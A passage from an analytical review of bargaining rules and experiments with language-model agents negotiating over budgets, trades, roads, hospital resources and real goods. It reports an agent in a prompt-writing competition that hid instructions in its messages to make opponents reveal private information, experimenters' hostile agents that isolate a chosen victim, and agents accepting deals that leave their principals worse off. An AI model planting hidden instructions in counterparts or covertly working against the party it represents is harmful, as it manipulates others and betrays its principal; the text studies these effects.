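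These results do not cover shared projects, because Endriss and colleagues assume that only one agent can hold each item and that agents value only what they hold themselves. Suppose a unit of compute on a shared project is worth 3 to each of three agents, A, B and C, and that A could use it privately for a value of 7. If A and B can move the unit to A's private use without C's consent, A gains 4 and B loses 3, so A can pay B 3.5 and both are better off. But C loses 3, and the total value falls from 9 to 7.

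Requiring the consent of everyone affected solves this problem. A would have to compensate B and C for losses of 3 each, a total of 6, which is more than the 4 it gains. The proof then works as before, but every change to a shared project needs everyone's agreement, so any agent can hold out for a larger payment. If consent isn't required, agents can wait for others to pay. Suppose the unit is in private use and worth 5 to A. If it moved to the shared project, A would lose 2, and B and C would gain 3 each. Either B or C could profitably pay A 2.5 to move it, but each would prefer the other to pay.

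### Rules for dividing a common budget

A funding rule replaces this trading with a formula. The agents report what each project is worth to them, and the rule divides the budget based on their reports. Suppose A, B and C share a budget of 90. Each unit of money spent on project P is worth 1 each to A and B and nothing to C, while each unit spent on project Q is worth 1 to C and nothing to A or B.

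The sum rule puts all 90 into P, because each unit produces a total of 2 there and only 1 in Q. If P gets *p*, the Nash product is *p* × *p* × (90 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = 60. The Nash product rule therefore gives P two thirds of the budget and Q one third.

Now add project S, which is worth 0.6 per unit to each of the three agents. It is the only shared project, since P and Q each leave out at least one agent.

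| Rule | P | Q | S | A and B get | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, with or without S | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 each | 0 |
| Nash product, without S | 60 | 30 | – | 60 each | 30 |
| Nash product, with S | 15 | 0 | 75 | 60 each | 45 |

The sum rule gives S nothing, because a unit spent on it produces a total value of only 1.8. Under the Nash product rule, S gets most of the money and replaces Q entirely, which leaves C better off. C values Q more than S, but a unit spent on S also benefits A and B.

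The sum rule guarantees the largest total but no minimum for any single agent. Under the Nash product rule with *n* agents, each gets at least 1/*n* of what it would get if it controlled the whole budget. The Nash product rule also makes it possible to trace where each agent's share of the money goes. In the last row of the table, C's 30 goes entirely to S, while A and B each have 7.5 in P and 22.5 in S, so no agent's share goes to a project that is worthless to it.

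This is especially useful when agents contribute their own money and can decide not to. For that case, Florian Brandl and colleagues showed in *Funding Public Projects* (2022) that the Nash product rule is efficient, spends each contribution only on projects the contributor finds acceptable, and gives agents a strong incentive to take part. Under the sum rule, C would be paying for P and would do better to keep its money.

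Many projects can't be funded in part. *Fair Public Decision Making* (Vincent Conitzer, Rupert Freeman and Nisarg Shah, 2017) studies sets of such indivisible decisions. Suppose the agents have three training runs to assign, and each must go entirely to P or Q. The sum rule assigns all three to P, while the Nash product is highest with two for P and one for Q. If there is only one run, some agent gets nothing, so no rule can guarantee each agent a third of its best possible payoff. The paper therefore uses a weaker guarantee, under which an agent could reach that third if one decision changed in its favour. Maximising the Nash product always meets it. The guarantee protects agents well when there are many small decisions, but hardly at all when one large project dominates the budget.

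Both rules rely on honest reports, and agents can exploit the two rules in different ways. Under the sum rule, C can get the whole budget by claiming that Q is worth 3 per unit. The same claim gains C nothing under the Nash product rule, because the scale of an agent's values doesn't affect the result.

An agent can exploit the Nash product rule by hiding its interest in a project that others will fund anyway. Suppose S is not available, and B has a private project R, worth 1.2 per unit to B alone. If all agents are honest, R receives no funding, and B's payoff is 60, all from P. If B claims to value only R, then P, Q and R receive 30 each, and B's payoff rises to 66, with 36 from R and 30 from P. A's payoff falls from 60 to 30, because A is now the only agent whose money supports P.

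B's lie works only if A has nowhere better to put its money. If A also had a private project worth 1.2 per unit, it would put its 30 there once B appeared to have no interest in P. P would then get nothing, and B would get 36 instead of 60. An agent that hides its interest in a shared project therefore takes a risk if it knows little about the other agents' alternatives.

### One project at a time or a package

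Agents can settle projects one by one or negotiate over all of them together. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) uses a case where negotiating over everything together is clearly better. Two agents divide 100 units of each of two resources. The first agent values them at 2 and 1 per unit, and the second at 1 and 2. If they split each resource equally, both get 150. If each takes all of the resource it values more, both get 200. An agent that has already settled the first resource has nothing left to offer in exchange for more of the second.

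The gain comes from the agents' different priorities. If both valued the first resource at 2 and the second at 1, trading one for the other would not raise the total.

A package can also let one party use a shared project as leverage. Suppose a shared project and B's private project each need the consent of both agents, A and B. B's private project harms A because it uses equipment that A needs.

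| Approved | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| the shared project | 10 | 4 |
| B's private project | −6 | 5 |
| both | 4 | 9 |

If the agents vote on each project separately, they approve the shared project and A rejects the other. B can instead refuse to approve the shared project unless A accepts both. A prefers getting 4 from both projects together to getting nothing, so if it believes the threat, it gives in and the total falls from 14 to 13. B would lose 4 by carrying out the threat, so it would need some way to commit to it.

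The Nash product rule doesn't prevent this. If lotteries over the whole package are allowed, the rule approves the shared project and gives B's private project a 43% chance. A then expects 7.4 and B expects 6.2. B gains because the rule measures both agents' gains from a fallback in which neither project happens. If the agents approve the shared project first and use that as the fallback for the second decision, B's project can't pass, since any chance of it would leave A worse off.

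But this order can also block a worthwhile trade. If B's private project were worth 8 to B, approving both projects would raise the total to 16, and A would still refuse. Side payments would help, because B could offer A between 6 and 8 for its consent. In the original case, B would offer at most 5 and A would turn it down. Payments don't remove B's leverage over the shared project, because B could still demand money for approving it. But A would no longer have to approve a wasteful project to get B's approval.

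Deciding on the shared project first works only when the projects can be separated. If A and B agreed to fund the shared project fully from their original 100 units of compute before discussing anything else, A would get its favourite deal.

### Negotiation protocols for language-model agents

Current standards for communication between agents cover little of this. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find each other, delegate tasks and negotiate. Albayaydh and Zhao report that more than 150 organisations have adopted A2A, but point out that it governs how messages travel and does not ensure that the resulting deals are efficient or fair.

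They propose adding negotiation rules on top of A2A, with software that checks each message before delivery. For example, it can reject an offer made out of turn or one that allocates more of a resource than exists. They tested this on the two-resource trade with two small Llama models, running 30 negotiations for each model and condition. The table gives the average total payoff in successful negotiations, as a percentage of the best possible.

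| Model | Free conversation | Fixed message format | Fixed format with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3 | 75.8 | 78.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1 | 83.5 | 82.8 |

In the basic version of the task, splitting both resources equally scores 75%, so the smaller model gained little from trading. Checking its messages with software made its results more consistent but hardly more efficient. This is unsurprising, because an equal split breaks none of the rules. To detect a missed trade, the software would need data on how much each resource is worth to each agent.

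With a fixed format, every negotiation ended in agreement. In free conversation, the smaller model reached agreement in 90% of negotiations and the larger model in 93.3%. But Albayaydh and Zhao read the smaller model's three failures and found that two were agreements the scoring software had missed. Its true rate was therefore about 97%, so the format prevented fewer impasses than the first figures suggest.

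Albayaydh and Zhao also ran a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is the best strategy, whatever the others do. The item was worth 90 to one bidder and 65 and 40 to the others. Llama 4 Scout, bidding for the agent with the highest value, bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions. Llama 3.1 8B did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. They take this as evidence that agents won't necessarily bid truthfully even when the mechanism makes that their best strategy. But the inaccurate bids may reflect imprecision more than strategy. They made no difference in this auction, since any bid above 65 wins at the same price if the others bid their true values.

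In one experiment, three agents had six rounds to agree on how to divide five tasks, and all three had to accept exactly the same assignment. They succeeded in only one of 24 attempts, with an outcome worth 52.2% of the best possible. The experimenters kept no transcripts, and every agent had to use a strict message format, so it isn't clear whether the agents failed at bargaining or at following the format. We can infer little about stronger models from this result, but it shows that a protocol for two agents may not extend easily to a larger group.

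Part of the auction protocol could be useful for Zlotkin and Rosenschein's coin toss. Before the auction closes, each bidder sends a cryptographic fingerprint of its bid, which hides the bid but prevents the bidder from changing it later. Two agents could toss a coin by each sending the fingerprint of a random number, then revealing their numbers and using the sum to decide the winner. An agent that saw it was about to lose might refuse to reveal its number, so the protocol should count a refusal as a loss.

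### A learned mediator

A mediator can propose a deal directly instead of checking the agents' messages. Endriss and colleagues note that it may be hard to find a central party with enough computing power and everyone's trust. Zlotkin and Rosenschein preferred protocols in which all agents follow the same rules, which avoids the need for such a party.

The model that Singh and colleagues trained to propose Nash's deal could act as such a mediator between two parties. It receives the value of each party's fallback, each party's budget and a weight for each party's priorities. It starts with random payoffs and refines them in 10 to 15 steps, applying the correction towards Nash's deal only in the later steps.

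The correction accounts for most of the model's performance. Without it, the average Nash product on artificial cases fell from almost the maximum to 24.3% of it. On CaSiNo, a collection of negotiations in which people divided food, water and firewood for a camping trip, it fell from 54.2% to 5.6%. Singh and colleagues attribute the 5.6% to the human data, because a model that imitates people who settle for poor deals will propose poor deals too. The 54.2% measures the product of the two parties' gains, so if both fell short by the same fraction, each would still get about 74% of its gain under Nash's deal.

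No proposal in the tests left a party below its fallback, largely because the procedure moves any such proposal back into the acceptable range. The efficiency scores may be somewhat too high, because Singh and colleagues tuned this correction on the same test cases they used to report results. They also excluded human negotiations that ended without a deal, where a mediator might help most.

The model proposes payoffs rather than a division of the items, so someone still has to find a division that produces them. It also takes the reported fallbacks as given. In the compute example, a fallback worth 100 raised B's payoff under Nash's rule by 50, so B would gain 50 by convincing the mediator of a nonexistent offer. Singh and colleagues compared the model's proposals with calculated optima but did not test whether negotiating agents would report honestly or accept the proposals.

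## What language-model agents do in multi-party negotiations

The three agents in Albayaydh and Zhao's task-assignment experiment almost never agreed. Language-model agents have agreed far more often in other experiments, some with six parties. But an agreement rate doesn't measure how much each party gained, and some of these agreements left a party worse off than it would have been without a deal.

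### A construction project with secret scores

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on a game adapted from a classroom negotiation exercise. In the base game, six parties negotiate over a sports complex. They include the company that wants to build it, the ministry that would help pay for it, environmentalists, and neighbouring cities that expect to lose tourists. The parties have to settle five issues, such as the location and the compensation for other cities. Each issue has three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals.

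Each party has a secret threshold and a secret score for every option. Its scores for a whole deal add up to at most 100. A deal passes if it meets the thresholds of at least five parties, including the company and the ministry, which both have a veto. If no deal passes, each party normally gets a payoff equal to its threshold. The thresholds are the disagreement point, so a party gains from a deal only the amount by which its score exceeds its threshold.

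In one run with GPT-4, the company had a threshold of 55 and was considering a deal worth 58 to it. The ministry wanted a different location, which would have lowered the company's score by 6, to 52. The company's agent accepted the new location to win the ministry's consent, but offset most of this loss by proposing less compensation for the other cities, which raised its score by 5, to 57.

In the negotiations run by Abdelnabi and colleagues, the company's agent opens with its ideal deal. The agents then take 24 turns, each seeing only the last six messages, and the company's agent names the final deal. With GPT-4 in every role, the final deal passed in 81% of about 20 negotiations. The rate was 20% for GPT-3.5 and between 45% and 76% for five other models. These models are all old now, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

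GPT-4's deals met all six thresholds in only 33% of negotiations. In another 48%, the deal passed but gave one party less than it would have got without a deal. More than half of the deals that passed therefore left a party worse off than no deal would have.

For comparison, the experimenters wrote a simple program that starts from a random deal and changes one option at a time until each party in turn reaches its threshold. The program found a passing deal in 37% of cases and one that met all six thresholds in 28%. GPT-4 was much better than the program at satisfying five parties, but only slightly better at satisfying everyone. In one of the other games, the program satisfied everyone in 22% of cases, compared with 10% for GPT-4.

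### Greedy and hostile parties

The experimenters also gave some agents different aims without telling the others. They told greedy agents to get as high a score as possible while still seeking a deal. They told hostile agents to isolate one party by pushing for deals that party would oppose but others might support, and a hostile agent scored more than 100 if the talks failed. With a hostile agent present, a deal counted as successful only if it met the thresholds of the other five parties. The table gives the results for GPT-4.

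| Agents | Deal passed | Deal met all six thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| All seek compromise | 81% | 33% |
| One greedy party that wants limits on the project | 57% | 30% |
| Two greedy parties that benefit from the project | 65% | 15% |
| Greedy company | 27% | 9% |
| All greedy | 26% | 11% |
| One hostile party that picks its own victim | 63% | – |
| One hostile party with an assigned victim | 58% | – |

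Each row covers about 20 negotiations, so the differences between 57%, 58%, 63% and 65% amount to one or two negotiations. The drop is much larger when the company is greedy. The company's agent has to guess what the others will accept, unlike a proposer in Volden and Wiseman's legislature, and when it asks for more, it usually asks for too much. If another party is greedy, the company's final deal may give that party extra at the expense of the others or the company itself.

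A hostile agent that picked its own victim tended to make proposals that clearly went against the majority, and the other agents often repeated the majority's view. A hostile agent did more damage when it was assigned a victim, especially when its preferences matched those of the company and the ministry. The victim then got a lower score in the final deal.

### What the replications found

García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, repeated the test with other models, running ten negotiations for each. The final deal passed in eight negotiations with GPT-4o Mini, seven with Llama 3.3 70B and six with Qwen 2.5 32B. Such small differences are weak evidence of which model negotiates best. The order reverses if we count only deals that satisfied all six parties, which Qwen reached three times, Llama once and GPT-4o Mini never.

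García and colleagues then removed the negotiation. The company's agent read the public description of the game, reasoned alone and named a final deal. GPT-4o Mini's deal passed in nine of ten runs when it reasoned once and in eight of ten when it reasoned six times, compared with eight of ten after a full negotiation. The agent can infer much of what the other parties want from the description, since environmentalists obviously want environmental improvements and the other cities want compensation. The other agents also never vote. The software counts a party as accepting any deal that meets its threshold, so those agents can affect the result only by persuading the company's agent. García and colleagues conclude that the game mostly tests whether a model can infer a compromise from the rules and follow the required format.

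They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all parties get the same and 1 when one party gets everything. GPT-4o Mini's deals averaged 0.11 with negotiation and 0.11 or 0.13 without it, so negotiating made little difference to the distribution either. Deals were most unequal in the games with greedy agents.

García and colleagues go too far when they also argue that, because nearly all passing deals are on the Pareto frontier, agents that have found one have almost nothing more to gain together. By their own count, 62 of the 77 passing deals in the base game are on the frontier, but the parties' average score ranges from 51.5 to 69.8 across the passing deals, so the total still depends heavily on which deal they choose. In another game, only 34 of 89 passing deals are on the frontier, so a group that stops at the first passing deal could easily miss one that is better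 for some parties and worse for none.

A second replication, *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026), found errors in the scoring software. The software lowered the company's threshold by 10 points in every game. If the company's last message contained no readable deal, the software counted the most recent readable one instead. Both errors can inflate success rates. Most apparent leaks of secret scores happened because a model left out a formatting tag, which caused the software to show the model's private notes to everyone.

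Carrasco Pollo and colleagues confirmed that agents become greedy or hostile when told to, and that this worsens the group's results. But the models' relative performance changed from game to game, so the researchers doubt that the test can rank models objectively. They also added three measures (the sum, minimum and product of the parties' scores), partly to detect groups that raise the total at one member's expense.

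Both replications mainly used models from 2024. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (October 2026) tested newer reasoning models on a similar game, with five parties, five issues and up to 15 rounds. Its agents cast their own votes, which answers one of García's criticisms. Two reasoning models, one DeepSeek and one GPT, reached agreement in more than 94% of the baseline negotiations. Models without a reasoning stage often accepted deals below their own thresholds, which inflated their agreement rates and left their principals worse off than if there had been no deal.

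### A trading game for people and machines

A more direct measure of success is the share of the possible gains that a group achieves. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to compare 216 people with language models and with Bayesian agents, programs that update their estimates of the other players' values after each trade.

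Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone and work like money. The other colours have a different private value for each player, between $0.10 and $1.00. The players take turns, nine in total, offering chips of one colour for chips of another. Either of the others can accept, and if both do, the software picks one at random. If a red chip is worth $0.20 to its owner and $0.80 to another player, selling it for one green chip gains each of them $0.30.

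The people played 144 games in groups of three, and the experimenters repeated these games with three GPT-4o, three Gemini 1.5 Pro or three Bayesian agents. The table gives the group's average gain as a percentage of the largest total gain possible without making any player worse off.

| Colours, including green | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Bayesian agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 69 | 42 | 74 |
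| 3 | 59 | 62 | 42 | 80 |
| 4 | 54 | 54 | 37 | 73 |

The differences between people and GPT-4o were not statistically significant. The Bayesian agents clearly beat people when there were three or four colours, but not when there were two.

People and GPT-4o got similar totals by different means. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, and many said afterwards that they had tried to be fair. The language models made concessions, sometimes offering up to five chips for one, and many of their offers would have left them worse off. Other players accepted most of the models' offers, but the models used up chips they later needed for better trades. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and other players often refused.

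The Bayesian agents assume that another player will accept any trade that benefits it, which was true in these games because the other players were also Bayesian agents. They might not have this advantage elsewhere. The students in Ohio, for example, rejected unequal plans even when this cost them money. The comparison also uses group totals, so an agent's high score here doesn't mean that it would do well for its principal against a different kind of opponent.

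### An advisor, a coach or a delegate

In the follow-up experiment, *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played the trading game in groups of three with help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each group played three games, with a different kind of help in each. An advisor suggested a move, a coach commented on a move the player had drafted, and a delegate moved for the player, who could not veto the move. Players chose on every turn whether to use the help, and the other players could not see whether they had.

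The next table shows how much the group's gain changed when players had access to each kind of help, compared with people who had no AI, how often players used the help to make offers, and which kind they preferred. The remaining 21.4% of players preferred none.

| Help available | Change in group gain, in points of the possible total | Offers made with AI | Players who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
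| Advisor | +0.6 | 54.9% | 44.0% |
| Coach | +2.6 | 43.4% | 15.2% |
| Delegate | +8.4 | 48.5% | 19.3% |

The delegate result is suggestive at best. It is statistically significant on its own, but not after a correction for testing three kinds of help. The people without AI also came from the earlier experiment, so access to AI was not randomly assigned. The increase would take a group from 53.7% of the possible gains to about 62%. Groups made up entirely of AI agents reached only 59.5%, so the agent's skill alone can't easily explain the improvement.

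The average gain of 2.8 points per player is the group's 8.4-point gain divided among three people. It doesn't show what a player gained by choosing to delegate. That requires comparing users with non-users in the same games. Players who used the delegate for at least one offer averaged 20.1% of the group's possible total, while those who never did averaged 21.8%. Players in the earlier experiment, who had no AI, averaged 17.9%.

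Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegates improved the trades available to everyone. If so, a person who delegates helps the other players at least as much as themselves. But the players chose whether to delegate, and the better bargainers may have preferred to play without help, a problem Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. They also estimate a gain of 4.3 points for players who delegated, by dividing the average gain of 2.8 points by the share of players who did so (64.6%). This assumes that only those players gained, although the others seem to have benefited too.

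The researchers attribute the advisor's weaker results to people filtering out the AI's best suggestions. Players who asked the advisor for an offer changed it 29.4% of the time, more often making it smaller than larger. Only 30.5% of those who consulted the coach changed their draft. But accepted trades that used AI created almost as much value with the advisor as with the delegate ($3.20 against $3.29 per trade), and the number of these trades was almost equal. The gap was larger for trades that people proposed on their own, which created $2.68 per trade in the advisor games and $3.11 in the delegate games. Filtering can't directly explain that gap, because those offers didn't involve AI.

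### Dividing a road

In the trading game, players who can't agree on a trade keep their chips and can try again. In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) studied two agents dividing a single resource, the width of a road. One agent represented all autonomous vehicles and the other all human-driven vehicles. In each round, both claimed a share of the width. They reached agreement if their claims added up to no more than the full width, and any unclaimed part stayed unused.

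The agents had five rounds to reach an agreement, and each extra round reduced the value of the result by a tenth. If they failed to agree, a fallback rule divided the whole road in proportion to the density of each kind of traffic. This fallback was worth about 66% as much as an immediate agreement to use the whole road.

The experiment comprised 1,080 trials, all with the model Gemma 3 12B. The experimenters told each agent either to get as much road as possible or to seek a division that was fair to both sides. With background knowledge about traffic included in the prompts, the agreement rates were:

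| Instructions | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 31.9% |
| Only the agent for human drivers is fair | 54.8% |
| Only the agent for autonomous vehicles is fair | 83.7% |
| Both fair | 99.3% |

Fair agents almost always agreed but sometimes left part of the road unclaimed. Aggressive agents used nearly the whole road in 98% of their agreements, compared with 73% for fair agents. Across all trials, however, fair pairs reached such an agreement 72.6% of the time and aggressive pairs only 31.1%. A fair first-round agreement that leaves a tenth of the road unused is also worth more in total than the fallback.

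The agents did very little bargaining. Aggressive pairs averaged 3.77 rounds, but this average includes 92 failed negotiations that lasted five rounds each. The 43 agreements therefore took about 49 rounds in all, so nearly all of them came in the first round. When the opening claims were incompatible, later rounds almost never resolved the conflict. This resembles the incompatible demands of agents A and B in the compute example, except that nothing bound these agents to their first claims.

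When the two kinds of traffic were equally dense, aggressive agents agreed in only one of 15 trials (6.7%), so the percentage is weaker evidence than it looks. The difference between the two one-sided cases might come from the wording of the prompts. The aggressive agent for autonomous vehicles was told to maximise its share "even if this harms" human drivers, while its counterpart was given the milder instruction to do so even if this reduced the share available to autonomous vehicles.

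Zhou and colleagues found that background knowledge could also make agreement less likely. When only the agent for human drivers was fair, removing the knowledge raised the agreement rate from 54.8% to 70.4%. With the knowledge, that agent justified claiming more road by citing humans' slow reactions and need for larger safety gaps. It could regard these claims as fair. Normative disagreement might arise in this way between agents that have both been told to be fair.

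### Dividing hospital resources

In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) deliberately gave agents different ethical principles. Two agents, running on Llama 3.3 or Qwen 2.5, had three rounds to decide how to divide scarce hospital resources among eight patients. In one typical case, five patients needed intensive care and there were three beds.

One agent received texts on an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism, egalitarianism or Rawls's theory of justice, which gives priority to the worst-off. The other had no particular framework or was told to favour certain demographic groups over medical need. The experimenters chose cases in which the frameworks recommend different allocations, since otherwise the agents' principles would make no difference.

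The final joint allocation could meet fairness criteria that neither agent's own allocation met. An agent with an ethical framework partly corrected a biased partner and restored some access for the patients the partner had disfavoured, but it didn't fully change the partner's position. Agents also didn't consistently follow their assigned framework, so giving an agent a text about fairness doesn't guarantee that it will bargain for that idea of fairness.

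Chaki and colleagues attribute the limits of such debates to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no rule for combining individual rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem doesn't directly apply to several of the welfare functions in the experiment, such as the sum of the patients' benefits, because they use the size of each benefit and not only rankings.

The two agents in this experiment had less reason to hold out than those on the road, because they represented principles rather than patients and had no payoffs of their own to protect. Each submitted a final allocation after three rounds, so the negotiation could not end in an impasse and there was no agreement rate to report. The experiment shows that debate can moderate a biased proposal, but it does not test whether two agents with different principles would accept the same deal when refusing might get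 them a better one.

### How much depends on prompts, order and models

In the sports-complex game, the prompt strongly affected how often deals passed and which model did better. The fullest prompt told agents to score earlier deals, infer the others' preferences, list possible deals, choose one and plan ahead. With that prompt, GPT-4's final deal passed in only 15% of negotiations, compared with 20% for GPT-3.5, and GPT-4's agents tended to choose deals that suited themselves. GPT-4 reached its 81% after the experimenters removed the instructions to score earlier deals and list possible ones.

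In the 2025 trading-game experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than people, even with refined prompts, and about 90% of its offers were one-for-one chip trades. In the 2026 follow-up, agents using the same model with new prompts did somewhat better than people. Better prompts don't always help, however, because refining GPT-4o's prompts in the 2025 experiment made no significant difference.

The choice of model still matters. GPT-4o clearly did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro in the same trading games. In the sports-complex game, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 in only the company's role lowered the success rate from 81% to 50%. But these comparisons hold for particular tasks and prompts, and Carrasco Pollo's results suggest they may not carry over even to a similar game.

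The effect of proposal order is harder to judge. Most of these experiments choose the order at random, which prevents it from favouring one side on average but doesn't measure its effect. In the sports-complex game, the company always speaks first and last, so its advantage as proposer can't be separated from the effect of its role. *MASTraceBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a better design for a negotiation over a set of items with private values, running each of 100 cases twice with a different side making the first offer each time.

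In that benchmark, teams of Qwen3-32B agents discussed their moves among themselves while playing against a single agent. Across the six tasks, including negotiation, a team's final answer was rarely better than the best proposal any member had made at the start. Discussion mostly brought weaker proposals up to that level. This result, the road experiment and García's test without communication suggest that first proposals often matter more than the exchange that follows. But messages mattered a great deal in Yao and colleagues' resource game, where the agents had no public description from which to guess a compromise.

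### One budget for shared and private projects

None of these experiments has agents divide one budget between a shared project and private ones. The trading game, the road and the hospital involve only contested resources, because each chip, metre of road or intensive-care bed benefits whoever gets it. The sports complex comes closer, because most parties can gain from building it while disputing terms that favour some over others, including payments to neighbouring cities. But no party can propose spending the project's budget on a separate project of its own.

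The experiments therefore address only parts of the mixed problem. They show that agents can find a deal most parties accept, that they may leave one party worse off to do so, and that instructions to be greedy make an impasse more likely. They leave open whether an agent that drafts the budget would divert money from a project that benefits everyone, and whether the other parties would let it.

Fréchette and colleagues' experiment in Ohio could be repeated with language-model agents in place of the students, keeping the same budget, voting rule and private values. Agents that accept any plan above a fixed threshold, as the software does in the sports-complex game, should let a proposer take more than the students did. Agents told to be fair might protect the shared project, though such agents also left part of the resource unused in the road study. Running the test with several prompts and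 models, and with each agent proposing equally often, would show whether the result depends on the budget problem or on how the experimenters set up the agents.

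## When agents bargain for people and differ in skill

In most of the multi-party experiments, the same model played every role, and each agent had exact scores for its party's interests. Outside the laboratory, some people will have better agents than others, and agents will have to find out what the people they represent want. Both differences affect who gains from a deal.

A more skilled agent can help its principal by creating value (raising the total gain) or by claiming value (getting more of the total for its own side). In the compute example, moving 50 units from A's private project to the shared one creates value because it raises the payoffs from 100 and 125 to 150 and 175. If B's agent then bargains the shared project down to 25 units, it claims value for B, which gets 212.5. A gets 75, less than it had without the shared project.

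### Stronger and weaker models in one market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compared two of the company's own Claude models in a market for real goods. The participants were 69 volunteers from Anthropic's San Francisco office. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

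Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, and nobody told the participants about this. The participants exchanged goods based on one all-Opus run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

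The table gives the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
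| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

These differences are large, given that the median price was $12. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. The estimated differences may be somewhat too high, because the agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have found better opportunities.

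A higher price creates no value, since the buyer loses what the seller gains. Each side has a reason to upgrade from Haiku to Opus, but the estimates imply that if both do, the price rises by only 23 cents, so neither gets a noticeably better price. If Opus also costs more to run, both could end up worse off, as in a social dilemma.

The extra deals might have created new value, but Opus agents could also have won them by reaching the same buyers before Haiku agents did. The four runs produced 782 deals in total, with 186 in the real run, which was all Opus, and an average of 199 in the other three. Using Opus everywhere therefore did not clearly increase the number of deals, though the comparison is rough because one of the other three runs was also all Opus.

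People with weaker agents did not seem to notice their loss. On a fairness scale where 4 is balanced, deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku ones. This is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference, because statistical significance required at least 20 of the 28 to prefer Opus. But the participants could see the results of all four runs when they answered. Someone who sees only one result would find it even harder to know that a better agent could have got more.

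Telling an agent to be aggressive made no clear difference in the market. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference fell to about $1 and was not significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. But when two agents had to divide a road, aggressive instructions made most negotiations fail. One likely reason is that a seller in a market can turn to another buyer, while the agents on the road could only bargain with each other.

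### Warmth, dominance and impasse

Agents can differ in skill even when they all run on the same model. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues held a competition in which 253 people wrote prompts for agents based on GPT-4o mini, and every agent negotiated against every other. In this competition, opponents routinely walked away from an agent that tried only to win. The 2025 preprint covers about 120,000 negotiations. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that a 2026 version covers 182,812, with prompts from 286 people.

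In one task, a buyer and a seller haggled over the price of a chair, so the agents could only divide a fixed gain. The other two tasks, a lease and a job offer, involved several issues, so the agents could also create value by trading concessions. Every prompt included a reminder that the agent could walk away.

Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and an understanding of the other side's needs. They then estimated how an agent's results varied with its warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached deals significantly more often in all tasks. In the lease and job negotiations, they also created more value and earned more points for themselves.

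Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, dominant agents claimed more, and warmth no longer had a significant effect on the value created. So warm agents created value mainly by avoiding impasse, not by finding better trades. An agent that reaches a deal 90% of the time and earns 50 points per deal averages 45 points per negotiation. One that reaches a deal only 60% of the time but earns 60 points per deal averages 36. A study of completed deals alone would rank the second agent higher because it would leave out the negotiations that ended without a deal.

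The participants chose how warm to make their agents, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other ways. The estimates include only warmth and dominance, so they can't rule this out. The agents also rated the impression their counterparts made, and these ratings correlated with ratings by people who negotiated against the same kinds of agents (r = 0.54).

Some successful tactics had little to do with ordinary negotiation skill. One of the most effective agents hid instructions in its messages that led opponents to reveal private information, according to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*. An agent could use such information to find trades that benefit both sides, but also to learn how much the opponent will concede.

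Access to strong agents may depend on money. Clubic reports that OpenAI offers its personal agents based on GPT-6 Astra only to customers on two of its paid plans. Vaccaro told the Financial Times that agents could help people who could never afford a negotiator, but that they could widen gaps if the best ones go first to people with more resources.

### Capability and provider in a supply chain

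Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a seller. The two had to agree on a quantity, which determined how much they earned together, and a total payment, which divided those earnings. Only the buyer knew how strong demand was, so the seller had to infer it from the buyer's offers.

The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations. Not counting the cost of delay, their joint profit was 95.4% of the largest possible. The share was 98.9% for the most capable models and 91.0% for the weakest, so capability did increase joint profit here. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest.

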